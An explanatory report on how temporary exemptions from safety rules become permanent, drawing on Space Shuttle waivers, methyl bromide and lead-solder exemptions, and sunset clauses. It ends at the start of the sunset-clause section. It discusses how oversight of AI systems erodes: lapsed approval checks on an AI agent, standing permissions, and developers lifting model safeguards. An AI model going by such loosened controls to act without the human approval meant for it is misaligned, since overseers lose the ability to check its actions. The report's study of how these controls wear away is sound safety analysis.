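# How temporary exemptions from AI safety controls tend to become permanent

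## What an exemption is and where AI rules allow one

An exemption from a safety rule is permission for a named party or system not to follow a rule that otherwise applies to it. For example, a company might use an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. The company requires a person to approve every change the agent makes to customer records. During a move to a new database, the approvals slow the work down, so a manager exempts the agent from the check for two weeks. The move goes smoothly, but nobody turns the check back on when the two weeks end because nobody is responsible for doing so. A year later, the agent is still editing customer records without approval, although no one decided that it should.

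Regulators and engineers knew this pattern long before AI agents existed, and the power to grant exemptions is very common. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) searched the texts of US federal law by computer and found about one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. The count includes both exceptions written into the rules and provisions that authorize an agency to excuse someone case by case, but it misses most individual grants because agencies seldom publish them in the texts searched. It therefore shows how widespread the power is, but not how often officials use it or how long the exemptions last.

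### The terms

Officials use the words "waiver" and "exemption" inconsistently. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. Its 2017 recommendation, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, uses "waiver" when Congress expressly gave an agency the power to grant one and "exemption" when Congress only implied that power. Coglianese and colleagues think the label matters less than the effect. They divide exemptions into dispensations, which an agency grants case by case once a rule exists, and carveouts, which are part of the rule and cover a whole category. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, for instance, contained a carveout for existing factories, because some of its duties to cut pollution applied only to new or significantly modified ones. The rest of this report uses "exemption" for all of these.

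A *waiver* is a case-by-case exemption granted by an official who has the power to set a requirement aside. For example, the US Secretary of Homeland Security waived more than two dozen laws, including some that would have required environmental reviews, so that work on a border wall could go ahead.

A *variance* lets the holder meet a rule's purpose by other means, usually under conditions. The holder still has to provide the protection, whereas the holder of a waiver may not have to provide anything in its place. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, grants a permanent variance to an employer who can prove that its own methods keep workers as safe as the standard would. The aviation regulator's "waivers" for drone pilots are also variances, because the pilot has to show that another way of flying is just as safe. Microsoft's *exemption structure*, the documentation for exemptions from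 policies on its Azure cloud service, makes the same distinction. Its "Mitigated" category is for customers who meet the policy's intent by another method, and its "Waiver" category is for customers who accept non-compliance for a time.

An *extension* is extra time to comply, and it works as an exemption until the new deadline. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The deadline for standalone high-risk systems moved back 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on such systems excessive and complains that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. Whether or not Raposo is right about the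 Act, extra time does not settle whether a rule is a good one, and the same dispute can return at the new deadline.

OSHA's "temporary variance" is also an extension, for employers who cannot meet a new standard by its starting date because staff, materials or equipment are unavailable. OSHA does not accept the cost of compliance as a reason, and the employer must show that it is taking every available step to protect its workers in the meantime. Those steps are *compensating measures*, substitute protections that the holder must keep up while the normal safeguard is set aside. In computer security, the US standards institute NIST calls them *compensating controls* and requires them to give "equivalent or comparable protection". The manager in the opening example could have required an engineer to read a log of the agent's changes every morning as a compensating measure. The protection would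 arguably not have been comparable, since the engineer would find a bad change only after the agent had made it.

A *sunset clause* ends a law, rule or permission on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. According to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause*, legislators include one when they think Parliament should have the chance to decide on the law's merits again after a fixed period. A small example in AI policy is the council of agency AI chiefs provided for in an April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. The council ends five years after the memorandum's issue unless OMB's director authorizes it to continue. A sunset clause sets the *default at expiry*, which is whether an exemption lapses or continues if nobody has made a decision by the end date.

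A legal default can last for decades if nobody acts to change it. British Acts often take effect only when a minister makes an order to start them, and the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD 2022) points to many sections of Acts that no minister has ever started. These include the whole of an Act passed in 1928 to fix the date of Easter, which has never been repealed but is still not in force nearly a century later.

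The last term is *baseline*, the level of protection in force in practice, as distinct from the level written in the rule. NIST and OMB documents use the word differently, for the written minimum. The two levels can be far apart, as they are for American medical devices. The law requires a rigorous premarket review of new devices, with an exception, the 510(k) program, for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already approved. According to a 2011 report cited by Coglianese and colleagues, 1% of devices reach the market through the full review. David Kessler, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said that the exception "became the rule". Products from the 510(k) program also made up 70% of the recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009, although a route that most devices take will produce most of the recalls even if its devices are no worse than others.

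### Why rules need exemptions

The people who write a rule cannot foresee every case it will apply to, and in some cases it fits badly. ACUS gives this as the main reason for letting agencies excuse people from rules. For example, a drone regulation based on one way of flying safely will also bind a pilot who has found another.

Emergencies are a second reason for exemptions. When the coronavirus spread in 2020, the FDA issued emergency authorizations for tests, treatments and vaccines because patients could not wait for the ordinary procedure.

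Following a safety rule can also raise the risk. OMB allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a required safeguard after finding in writing that compliance "would increase risks to safety or rights overall". For example, if an agency had to switch off a working flood-warning model until it finished the required tests, and the only fallback was a worse forecast, people on the flood plain would be in more danger. OMB also allows a waiver if compliance would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and an official who relies on that ground does not have to find that the waiver makes anyone safer.

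Finally, regulators use exemptions to learn. OSHA grants experimental variances so employers can try new safety techniques, and ACUS's *Temporary Rules* (2025) lists pilot programs among the reasons for giving a whole regulation an expiry date.

These reasons differ in how long they last. Emergencies end, late equipment arrives, and trials produce results, so an exemption granted for any of these reasons should have an end date, and renewing it should require a new reason. A rule that fits a case poorly today will probably still fit it poorly in two years, so the right remedy is a variance with no end date or a better rule. Some temporary exemptions become permanent because the official who granted them set a short term even though the problem was a lasting one.

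Some exemptions have none of these reasons behind them. Since 2005, American drinking-water law has exempted the fluids that gas producers use in hydraulic fracturing. Coglianese and colleagues write that no one had found the fluids safe in drinking water, and that Congress added the exemption under lobbying pressure from the producers.

### Three routes to permanence

A temporary exemption can become permanent if it is repeatedly renewed, if it quietly continues past its end date, or if the rule changes so that the exemption is no longer needed. Each leaves different evidence, so someone who looks for only one kind will miss the other cases.

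In *repeated renewal*, someone with authority reviews the exemption as it nears its end and grants it again. Each decision may be sensible, but a six-month waiver renewed nine times lasts five years without anyone having had to defend a five-year waiver. The holder also has less reason to spend money on compliance with each request that succeeds. Repeated renewal does at least leave a record, so an auditor can count the renewals and check whether the reasons changed or officials copied the same paragraph each time. Outside scrutiny of the decisions themselves may be limited, at least in the United States. The law there generally requires an agency to follow fewer procedural steps to lift an obligation than to impose one, according to Coglianese and colleagues.

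In *silent continuation*, the end date passes and the exemption continues without anyone deciding to extend it, as it did for the agent in the opening example. Whether this happens depends on the default at expiry and whether anything enforces it. In Microsoft's system, the end date is optional. If an administrator sets one, the exemption stops working on that date, but the record stays on file. If the administrator leaves it blank, the exemption runs until someone removes it. The manager intended the exemption to last two weeks, but nothing in the software enforced that limit.

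Regulators can produce the same effect by not enforcing a rule, and American agencies need no special authority from Congress to do so. A pending application can also exempt an employer in practice. OSHA may issue an interim order that lets an employer continue under existing conditions while the agency considers its request for a variance, so a slow review has the same practical effect as granting the variance.

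A 1973 regulation shows how long an exemption can last when no date is set for reviewing it. In that regulation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excused ships from water-pollution requirements. An EPA official later explained that the agency had not thought it "an important area to deal with". Coglianese and colleagues recount that ships went on discharging ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades. The water carried zebra mussels, which now clog drainage pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year. The EPA had not meant this exemption to be temporary, but the case shows that harm from an exemption can build up for a long time without prompting anyone to reopen the decision.

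The remaining route is *rewriting the rule to match the exemption*. Officials change the text to permit what the exemption allowed. In Coglianese and colleagues' terms, a dispensation becomes a carveout. A register of exemptions will then show the case as closed, because there is no longer anything to be exempt from. This can be the right outcome, and ACUS advises agencies to consider it when they have approved many similar waivers. But it is difficult to tell a rule that experience has proved too strict from one that people have merely got used to ignoring. It helps to look at the compensating measures. If every holder of the exemption had to provide a substitute protection, and the new rule drops both the substitute and the original safeguard, then the new rule is looser than the exemption was.

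*Reclassification*, which is closely related to this third route, means redefining a system so that the rule no longer covers it. This has the same effect as an exemption, but nobody records one. A rule's definitions can also limit what it covers in ways that are hard to notice. For example, an EPA regulation forbids hospitals to flush unused medicines down the drain, but only medicines that count as hazardous waste, and most do not. Hospital staff still lawfully flush most drugs, which a reader of the regulation could easily miss.

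### Where AI controls allow exemptions

Four kinds of AI control admit exemptions.

- Government risk rules: OMB requires US federal agencies to test and assess AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, and lets each agency's chief AI officer waive individual requirements.
- Product safety law: under Article 46 of the EU's AI Act, whose text appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, a national authority may admit a high-risk AI system to the market before its safety assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons and "for a limited period".
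- A developer's own safeguards: AI companies put protections around their models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and can lift them for a particular customer or test.
- An agent's permission checks: a user of Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, can answer a request to run a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", which creates a *standing permission*, a single approval that covers all later actions of the same kind.

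The person who grants an exemption may be a senior official who has to give written reasons, or a programmer who presses a key.

### The eight cases

The eight cases below all have a public record of who granted the exemption, on what terms, and what came of it. Three are from outside AI and old enough for the outcome to be known: safety waivers in the Space Shuttle programme, exemptions from chemical bans, and sunset clauses in American law. A fourth concerns European exceptions for scanning private messages and for algorithmic video surveillance. The other four deal directly with AI: the US government's AI rules, waivers for driverless cars and AI trials, safety tests that developers run without the usual safeguards, and the standing permissions that people give to agents. The cases are not a random sample, because exemptions that end on time and without incident attract few investigations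 and little press. The share of these eight that became permanent therefore can't be used to estimate the share among exemptions in general.

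## Safety waivers in the Space Shuttle programme

NASA lost two Space Shuttles and the seven people aboard each. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because a joint in a booster rocket leaked hot gas. Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth in 2003 because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had known about both hazards for years, but managers kept approving flights. Investigators later established who approved the flights and on what grounds, so the Shuttle's history shows in unusual detail how a safety exemption becomes routine.

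### Waivers and launch constraints

NASA required most Shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely after a failure. According to the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, engineers graded each part by the worst effect its failure could have. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and "Criticality 1R", for "redundant", if a backup would have to fail as well. A Criticality 1 part did not meet the fail-safe rule, so NASA could fly it only under a waiver. The part also went on a Critical Items List, with a written reason for keeping it.

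A 1980 rule at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, imposed a launch constraint for any open problem with a critical part. The constraint blocked launches until engineers resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude "that this problem will not occur" on the flight. A manager who wanted to launch anyway had to waive the constraint for that flight. The Shuttle's booster joints came to need both this single-flight waiver and NASA's other kind, which excused a part's design indefinitely.

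### The O-rings, 1977 to 1986

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between the cases, and another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. The second ring in each pair was a backup. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch either ring.

In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The designers had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but it opened, and a wide enough gap could leave the second O-ring unable to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, in 1978 and 1979, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either. In 1980 NASA still classified the joint as 1R, which treated the second ring as a backup. On the second Shuttle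 flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring in a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches, and nobody raised it at the review before the next flight.

After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that Ray was right and the field joint had no dependable backup. That December they changed the joint to Criticality 1 and recorded "loss of mission, vehicle and crew" as the effect of a leak. The joint now broke the fail-safe rule, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA managers told the Commission's staff that it was signed to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied. Glynn Lunney, who had helped approve the waiver as programme manager, testified that he had assumed there "really would be redundancy most of the time". The mistake was easy to make, because Marshall's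 problem reports still listed the joint as 1R until after the accident.

Erosion returned in February 1984, on the tenth flight. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held pressure in the laboratory. Managers accepted that margin of about 5% and kept flying. They now allowed erosion up to a limit, although it had been a sign that the design was not working as intended.

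From that flight on, more than half of all missions came back with damaged field joints. The likely cause was a pre-launch safety check in which technicians pumped air between the rings to confirm that they sealed. They had raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, letting jets of hot gas through. Thiokol and NASA knew this, but they kept the higher pressure because at a lower one the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

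In January 1985 a Shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and gas got past the primary O-ring in two field joints. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Its 18-page analysis reached headquarters as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

Engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the backup ring. That July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint on all further flights, then waived it for each of the next six. All six crews returned safely, but the Commission's flight table lists heat effects or erosion on nozzle rings after five of those flights and damage to field joints after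 two.

Mulloy testified that each review was meant to check that the latest damage was "within our experience base". Marshall's written rule was stricter and required a reason to believe that the problem would not occur on the next flight. Under Mulloy's test, a damaged ring that held made the next damaged ring easier to approve, because it added to the experience that managers compared new damage with. Mulloy did have a technical argument, because Marshall blamed the April failure on a leak check at too low a pressure and had since raised the pressure on nozzle joints too. But the higher pressure also caused erosion. Mulloy had put no constraint on the field joint, and Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the erosion estimate had failed for the nozzle joint, the one for the field joint was suspect as well.

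NASA's rules required Marshall to report a launch constraint to the programme manager in Houston. The Rogers Commission found that neither Arnold Aldrich, who held that post, nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official who chaired the final review, knew of the constraint or the six waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-ring problem, but it did not appear in the papers for Challenger's reviews.

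The constraint then dropped out of the records. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a request to close the O-ring problems while a team was still looking for a repair. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that Marshall had rejected the request, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. A manager had had to renew the exemption for each of the previous six flights, but for Challenger's it continued without anyone's signature.

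On the eve of the launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. In a bench test the year before, a ring at 50°F had failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes. Field joints had also suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The managers looked only at the flights with damage, which showed no clear link to temperature. The joint that failed the next morning was a field joint, covered by the waiver of March 1983. The constraint concerned the nozzle joint, but it would have kept Challenger on the ground if Mulloy had enforced it.

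### Columbia and 3,233 waivers

Foam insulation had been coming off the Shuttle's fuel tank for most of the programme's life. The accident board found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, according to findings published by Spaceflight Now. Managers came to treat the resulting damage as something to repair between flights.

Two Shuttle flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam hit a booster. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers cleared the next flight by restating earlier assessments of foam loss. That flight landed safely, and nobody discussed the strike at Columbia's pre-flight review. After foam hit Columbia, the chair of the mission management team looked up the reasoning for that clearance and called it "lousy" in an email. Managers also turned down the engineers' request for pictures of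 the wing. The engineers then had to show that the Shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. The Board thought managers should have had to show that it was safe.

The Board also found that the Critical Items List contained 5,396 hazards. Of these, 4,222 were Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of those had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years, which the Board took as a sign that NASA was not watching for changes in risk. A committee had already warned about the waivers in a 1988 report that the Board quoted, finding that the written reasons for keeping critical parts "appear biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'".

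The Board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, the programme the US Navy set up after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. SUBSAFE grants few waivers. A programme manager who wants to adjust a requirement needs approval from both the office responsible for the requirement and a separate office that checks compliance. At NASA, the managers responsible for cost and schedule could accept the risks themselves. The Board acknowledged that the organizations differ in size, complexity and mission, so the comparison can't show how many waivers the Shuttle needed. But SUBSAFE shows that offices outside the programme that benefits from a waiver can hold the power to grant it. The Board recommended this arrangement for NASA. Warwick reported in *Flight International* that one of the Board's members, Stephen Turcotte, said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

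Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that a two-year NASA review had reduced the Shuttle's waivers from nearly 6,000, on a wider count than the Board's, to about 500. Thousands were for parts that no longer flew, systems that NASA had since redesigned, or procedures it no longer needed. Others were duplicates, since a single type of problem could generate hundreds. The number of waivers therefore overstated the number of separate dangers, and cancelling those for unused parts did not make the Shuttle safer. But the excess waivers did harm, because managers could not pick out the ones that mattered. An assessment team had warned after a near-disaster in 1999 that the system "makes the risks accepted for launch invisible". Most of the waivers in force in 2003 had been there since NASA's previous clear-out, after the Challenger disaster.

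### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which people come to treat repeated departures from a safety norm as normal because no disaster has followed. In her account, engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each cycle started from whatever the last one had accepted, so the standard could move a long way without anyone deciding to move it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, had described something similar as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards a little after each safe return.

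The idea does not require anyone to act in bad faith. Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to the launch schedule, but told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the supposed violations turned out to be "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalled that the Commission had not understood the language NASA's managers used. For instance, "waiving" a requirement at NASA was a formal procedure with signatures, though the word can suggest ignoring the requirement.

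The idea also does not establish how often tolerated departures end in disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) extend it to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They write that their historical cases show how the process works, "not how often they end in failure". Some organizations that relaxed a rule and came to no harm may have been right to relax it. Two dozen safe flights were weak evidence that the O-rings were safe, but an accident does not prove that every accepted departure was a mistake.

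The main criticism of Vaughan is that this explanation excuses individuals. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson objected to treating the decision-makers as cogs and the disaster as inevitable. The Rogers Commission had held them responsible. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarises the Commission as concluding that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Some people inside the same culture did see the danger. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in July 1985 that a similar failure in a field joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". But he also told the Commission that he had had a "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in conditions like those of past flights. If even the most worried engineer accepted erosion within the range already seen, the managers'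 acceptance of it is weak evidence of recklessness.

Vaughan argues that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct, and that organizations produce such mistakes systematically, so replacing the managers would not prevent the next one. The Columbia accident supports this, since NASA repeated the pattern 17 years later with a different hazard. The Board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker evidence, because she worked for it as a staff researcher and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*. The claim that managers followed the rules also goes too far. Marshall did not report the launch constraint to Houston as required, and Mulloy waived it on a looser test than the written one. Mulloy could have done both in good faith, but a manager outside the booster project who had to countersign each waiver could have noticed these departures from the rules.

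## Chemical exemptions: methyl bromide and lead in electronics

Users of a banned chemical normally have to ask an outside body for an exemption, whereas NASA managers could usually grant their own waivers. The results have varied widely. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide fell from 16,050 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2026. The European Union's directive on hazardous substances in electronics, known as RoHS, still exempts one type of lead solder, as it has since its ban took effect in 2006. In both cases, exemptions were first granted because some users had no workable substitute.

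### How the methyl bromide exemptions worked

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and stored goods. The Montreal Protocol banned industrialized countries from producing or importing it from 2005, and developing countries from 2015, except for uses that qualified as "critical". *Decision Ex.II/1*, adopted by the treaty's member countries, called these exemptions "limited, temporary derogations from the phase-out".

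Farmers had to apply for methyl bromide exemptions through their government. The government nominated a particular use, such as growing young strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island in Canada, and stated how many tonnes it needed for a given year. Under *Decision IX/6* of the parties to the Montreal Protocol, a use qualified only if going without the gas threatened to disrupt the market significantly and no feasible substitute suited the crop and place. The government also had to minimize use and emissions and draw on existing stocks first. Besides showing that nothing else worked, an industrialized country had to show that it had research programmes to develop and introduce substitutes.

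A committee of experts under the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examined each nomination. According to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), the committee could recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, and it started from the last approved amount. A substitute counted as feasible only if growers could keep producing the crop to existing market standards.

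All the parties then decided the tonnage at their annual meeting. *Decision XVII/9*, on the exemptions for 2006 and 2007, set separate limits for use and new production. A country whose use limit was higher than its production limit had to make up the difference from stocks. Each permission covered a named year, so the exemption would have lapsed if the parties had failed to agree on the next one.

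The table gives the total tonnages that the parties approved for all countries. The figures up to 2024 come from TEAP, and the last comes from *Decision XXXVI/8*.

| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 2012 | 1,261 | 2019 | 117 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 2013 | 611 | 2020 | 89 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2014 | 484 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2015 | 745 | 2022 | 44 |
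| 2009 | 5,255 | 2016 | 658 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 2017 | 290 | 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2018 | 245 | 2025 | 2.85 |

The total rose in 2015 because the ban began to apply to developing countries, which then needed their own exemptions. It rose again in 2023 because South Africa requested an exemption again after a year without a request.

### What drove the tonnage down

The cap on exemptions shrank almost every year, though no schedule required it to. In 2004 the parties had agreed only that countries should avoid any increase, except in unforeseen circumstances. The reviews trimmed the requests (industrialized countries asked for 18,704 tonnes for 2005 and got 14% less), but the requests themselves fell much further. In every year from 2006 to 2014, industrialized countries asked for less in total than the parties had approved for the year before, and by 2014 the parties were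 approving every request in full.

Governments could ask for less methyl bromide because growers were changing their methods. Some switched to other fumigants, and others steamed the soil, grafted their plants or stopped growing in soil. In developing countries, a fund set up under the treaty paid for much of the change. By the 2015 deadline, users there had replaced 91.5% of the methyl bromide covered by the ban.

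However, part of the early fall in exemptions only removed permission that was not being used. The European Union was allowed 4,393 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005 and used 2,530. American companies also held stocks of almost 13,000 tonnes in 2004 and about 10,000 a year later. TEAP warns that a falling exemption does not prove that users adopted substitutes, because they may have been using up stocks.

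A cap that is not allowed to rise can still stay at about the same level for years. Australia's exemption remained between 28 and 33 tonnes from 2011 to 2023, and Canada's was 5.261 tonnes for six years in a row. Canada had a reasonable case, because rules to protect groundwater on Prince Edward Island ruled out the fumigants that had replaced methyl bromide elsewhere, and raising the plants without soil was expensive on a large scale. Canada was still reporting these difficulties when it adopted a plan to stop requesting exemptions by 2026. It cut its request for 2025 by 26% and promised the other parties that it would not submit another. In June 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to the Farms.com article *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

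The treaty puts no cap on methyl bromide used to stop pests from crossing borders. Governments do not have to nominate these quarantine and pre-shipment uses or show that they are looking for substitutes. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) puts them at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, half of what the critical-use exemptions allowed at the start and only about 20% less than a few years earlier. TEAP considers several alternatives for pre-shipment treatment safer and at least as effective. The comparison with critical uses is imperfect, because an importing country may require exporters to use methyl bromide, as India does for logs. New Zealand nevertheless cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, partly by having logs fumigated on arrival in India.

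When one exemption is capped and another is not, users also have a reason to get their use classified under the uncapped one. The United States is the only country that counts fumigating the soil of plant nurseries as a quarantine use. Other countries treated it as an ordinary use and phased it out through the critical-use process. American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes under the quarantine label in 2009, when the country's critical-use exemption was 4,262 tonnes. Counting the nursery use under the critical-use exemption would have made that exemption about a third larger. TEAP also cites surveys that found unreported use of methyl bromide in sectors with neither exemption, so real use outside quarantine is probably above the official figure of zero for 2026.

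### The RoHS renewal rule

RoHS limits lead to 0.1% by weight of any single material in electrical equipment, and an annex lists the exempt uses. A manufacturer or any other company in the supply chain can apply for an exemption under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/65/EU* (2011), the current version of the law. The European Commission considers whether reliable substitutes exist, whether replacing the substance would do more harm than good, and what the replacement would cost society. For exemptions already on the list in July 2011, the maximum term was five years for most equipment and seven for medical devices and monitoring instruments. The Commission can renew them any number of times.

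A company that wants to renew an exemption must apply at least 18 months before its end date. If nobody applies, the exemption ends on that date. An application keeps it valid until the Commission decides, however long that takes, and if the Commission refuses, users get another 12 to 18 months. ZVEI (2024), the German electrical industry's association, therefore tells its members that an exemption may outlast the date in the directive.

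Applying for renewal therefore always gives a company more time, and its application protects every other company that relies on the same exemption. But the European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure* explains that equipment needing a new exemption must comply with the ban until the Commission grants the exemption.

There is a good argument for letting an existing exemption continue, because a manufacturer that applied on time should not have to stop production when officials are slow. American law similarly protects car makers with temporary safety exemptions. But the rule also means that delay does almost no harm to the Commission or the applicants. The Commission used to have a deadline of six months before the end date. *Directive (EU) 2017/2102* (2017) removed it because the Commission had found it unworkable. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that businesses could rely on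 the old exemption in the meantime, and asked for "a realistic deadline" to come out of a general review due by July 2021. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2023), one reason for that review was that the exemption procedures were complex and had proved partly impracticable.

### One exemption from 2006 to 2026

Entry 7(a) on the RoHS list exempts solder that is at least 85% lead. Manufacturers value this solder mainly for its high melting point, because the joints inside a component must not melt when the component is later soldered to a circuit board.

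The exemption started with the ban in July 2006. The 2011 directive set it to expire on 21 July 2016 for most equipment, and industry applied for a renewal in January 2015. Two years later officials were still discussing the request, as the electronics trade association IPC reported in *RoHS Exemptions Unlikely to Be Published Before Fall 2017* (2017). On 1 March 2018 the Commission renewed the exemption until 21 July 2021, in *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2018/742* (2018).

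Companies applied again in January and October 2020. The Commission's consultants finished their study in 2022, but the Commission did not adopt a decision until 8 September 2025. That decision, *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/1802* (2025), kept the old entry until 30 June 2027 and added seven narrower entries, which run until 31 December 2027, for uses such as attaching chips and sealing ceramic packages.

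That directive came into force on 11 December 2025. A new renewal request for 7(a) arrived the next day and also affects the seven narrower entries, according to GreenSoft, a company that sells compliance software, so none of the new end dates binds until the Commission decides again. The applicants had little choice but to move quickly. To keep the old entry beyond June 2027, they had to apply 18 months ahead, which left them 19 days from the directive's entry into force.

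The solder exemption for most equipment was past its end date for about five years and nine months of the just over nine years between July 2016 and September 2025. This was the silent continuation described earlier, except that here the law provided for it.

### The case that some lead has no replacement

The Commission accepted much of the industry's argument. It found in 2025 that lead-free solders existed for some uses, but that for others they would be unavailable or too unreliable for at least three years. Makers of other parts argue similarly. ESCHA (2023), which makes electrical connectors, supported a longer exemption for copper alloys with up to 4% lead because it could realistically replace little of this material in the short term. ESCHA had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the Öko-Institut, which assessed the exemption for the Commission, also recommended an extension.

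In 2017 the EU stopped setting end dates for pipe organs and took them out of RoHS altogether, because nobody had found an alternative to the lead alloy in their pipes. Most organs stay in the same place for centuries, so including them would have saved very little lead. A permanent exclusion made sense because the problem was a lasting one.

High-lead solder is a harder case, because the Commission also found that manufacturers used the exemption "sometimes without any technical need for it". Entry 7(a) described a material, so any manufacturer could use it for almost any purpose, and the entry's wording had not changed since it was introduced. The seven narrower entries are meant to separate the uses that need the solder from those that do not.

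The Commission has narrowed other lead exemptions in the same round of decisions. The general exemption for lead in steel ends on 11 December 2026, and two more specific ones replace it. One lowers the limit for galvanized steel from 0.35% lead to 0.2%. Renewal requests have already been submitted for the replacements.

### Why the outcomes differed

Better substitutes explain a good deal of the difference. The parties to the Montreal Protocol recognized that feasible alternatives existed for most uses of methyl bromide, while the Commission could not say that lead-free solder was reliable everywhere. But Down To Earth (2004) reported that industrialized countries had won their first exemptions by arguing that methyl bromide had no economically viable substitute. Growers found or adopted many of the alternatives while the exemptions were in force, and governments had to show research on alternatives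 to get another exemption. A lack of substitutes also cannot explain why exporters still use methyl bromide where other treatments work, or why manufacturers use lead solder where they do not need it.

RoHS has no equivalent to the tonnage cap on methyl bromide. A manufacturer can use as much exempt solder as it wants, and new manufacturers can start using it without permission. The exemption process therefore gives the Commission no yearly total that would show whether industry is becoming less dependent on lead. The methyl bromide cap mostly followed requests that were already falling, but it prevented large increases and made it easy to spot a country that had stopped improving.

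Both systems put the initial burden of proof on the applicant, but they differ in how much each applicant has to prove. A methyl bromide nomination covered one use in one country, and the committee could reject part of it without affecting anyone else. The solder applications covered a whole industry, so manufacturers with a real need secured the exemption for those without one. Once an application is submitted, the Commission also has to complete a study and consult the member states before the exemption can change.

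Whether exemptions lapsed or continued by default at expiry probably affected their survival less than one might expect. Methyl bromide exemptions would have lapsed every year without a decision, but the parties still approved some for 21 years in a row. The Commission renewed the solder exemption both times it reached a decision, so if the default had been to lapse, it might only have renewed the exemption sooner. The continuation rule did let manufacturers with no technical need for the solder keep their exemption for more than four years after July 2021 while the Commission worked out how to narrow it.

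## Sunset clauses in American law

Under a sunset clause, an entire law, power or agency ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents of a federal law normally have to get a repeal through both houses of Congress and past the president, but if the law has a sunset clause, they only have to block its renewal. For decades, American legislatures have put end dates on tax breaks, state agencies and surveillance powers. Few of these are exemptions from safety rules, but they show how often temporary measures end on schedule.

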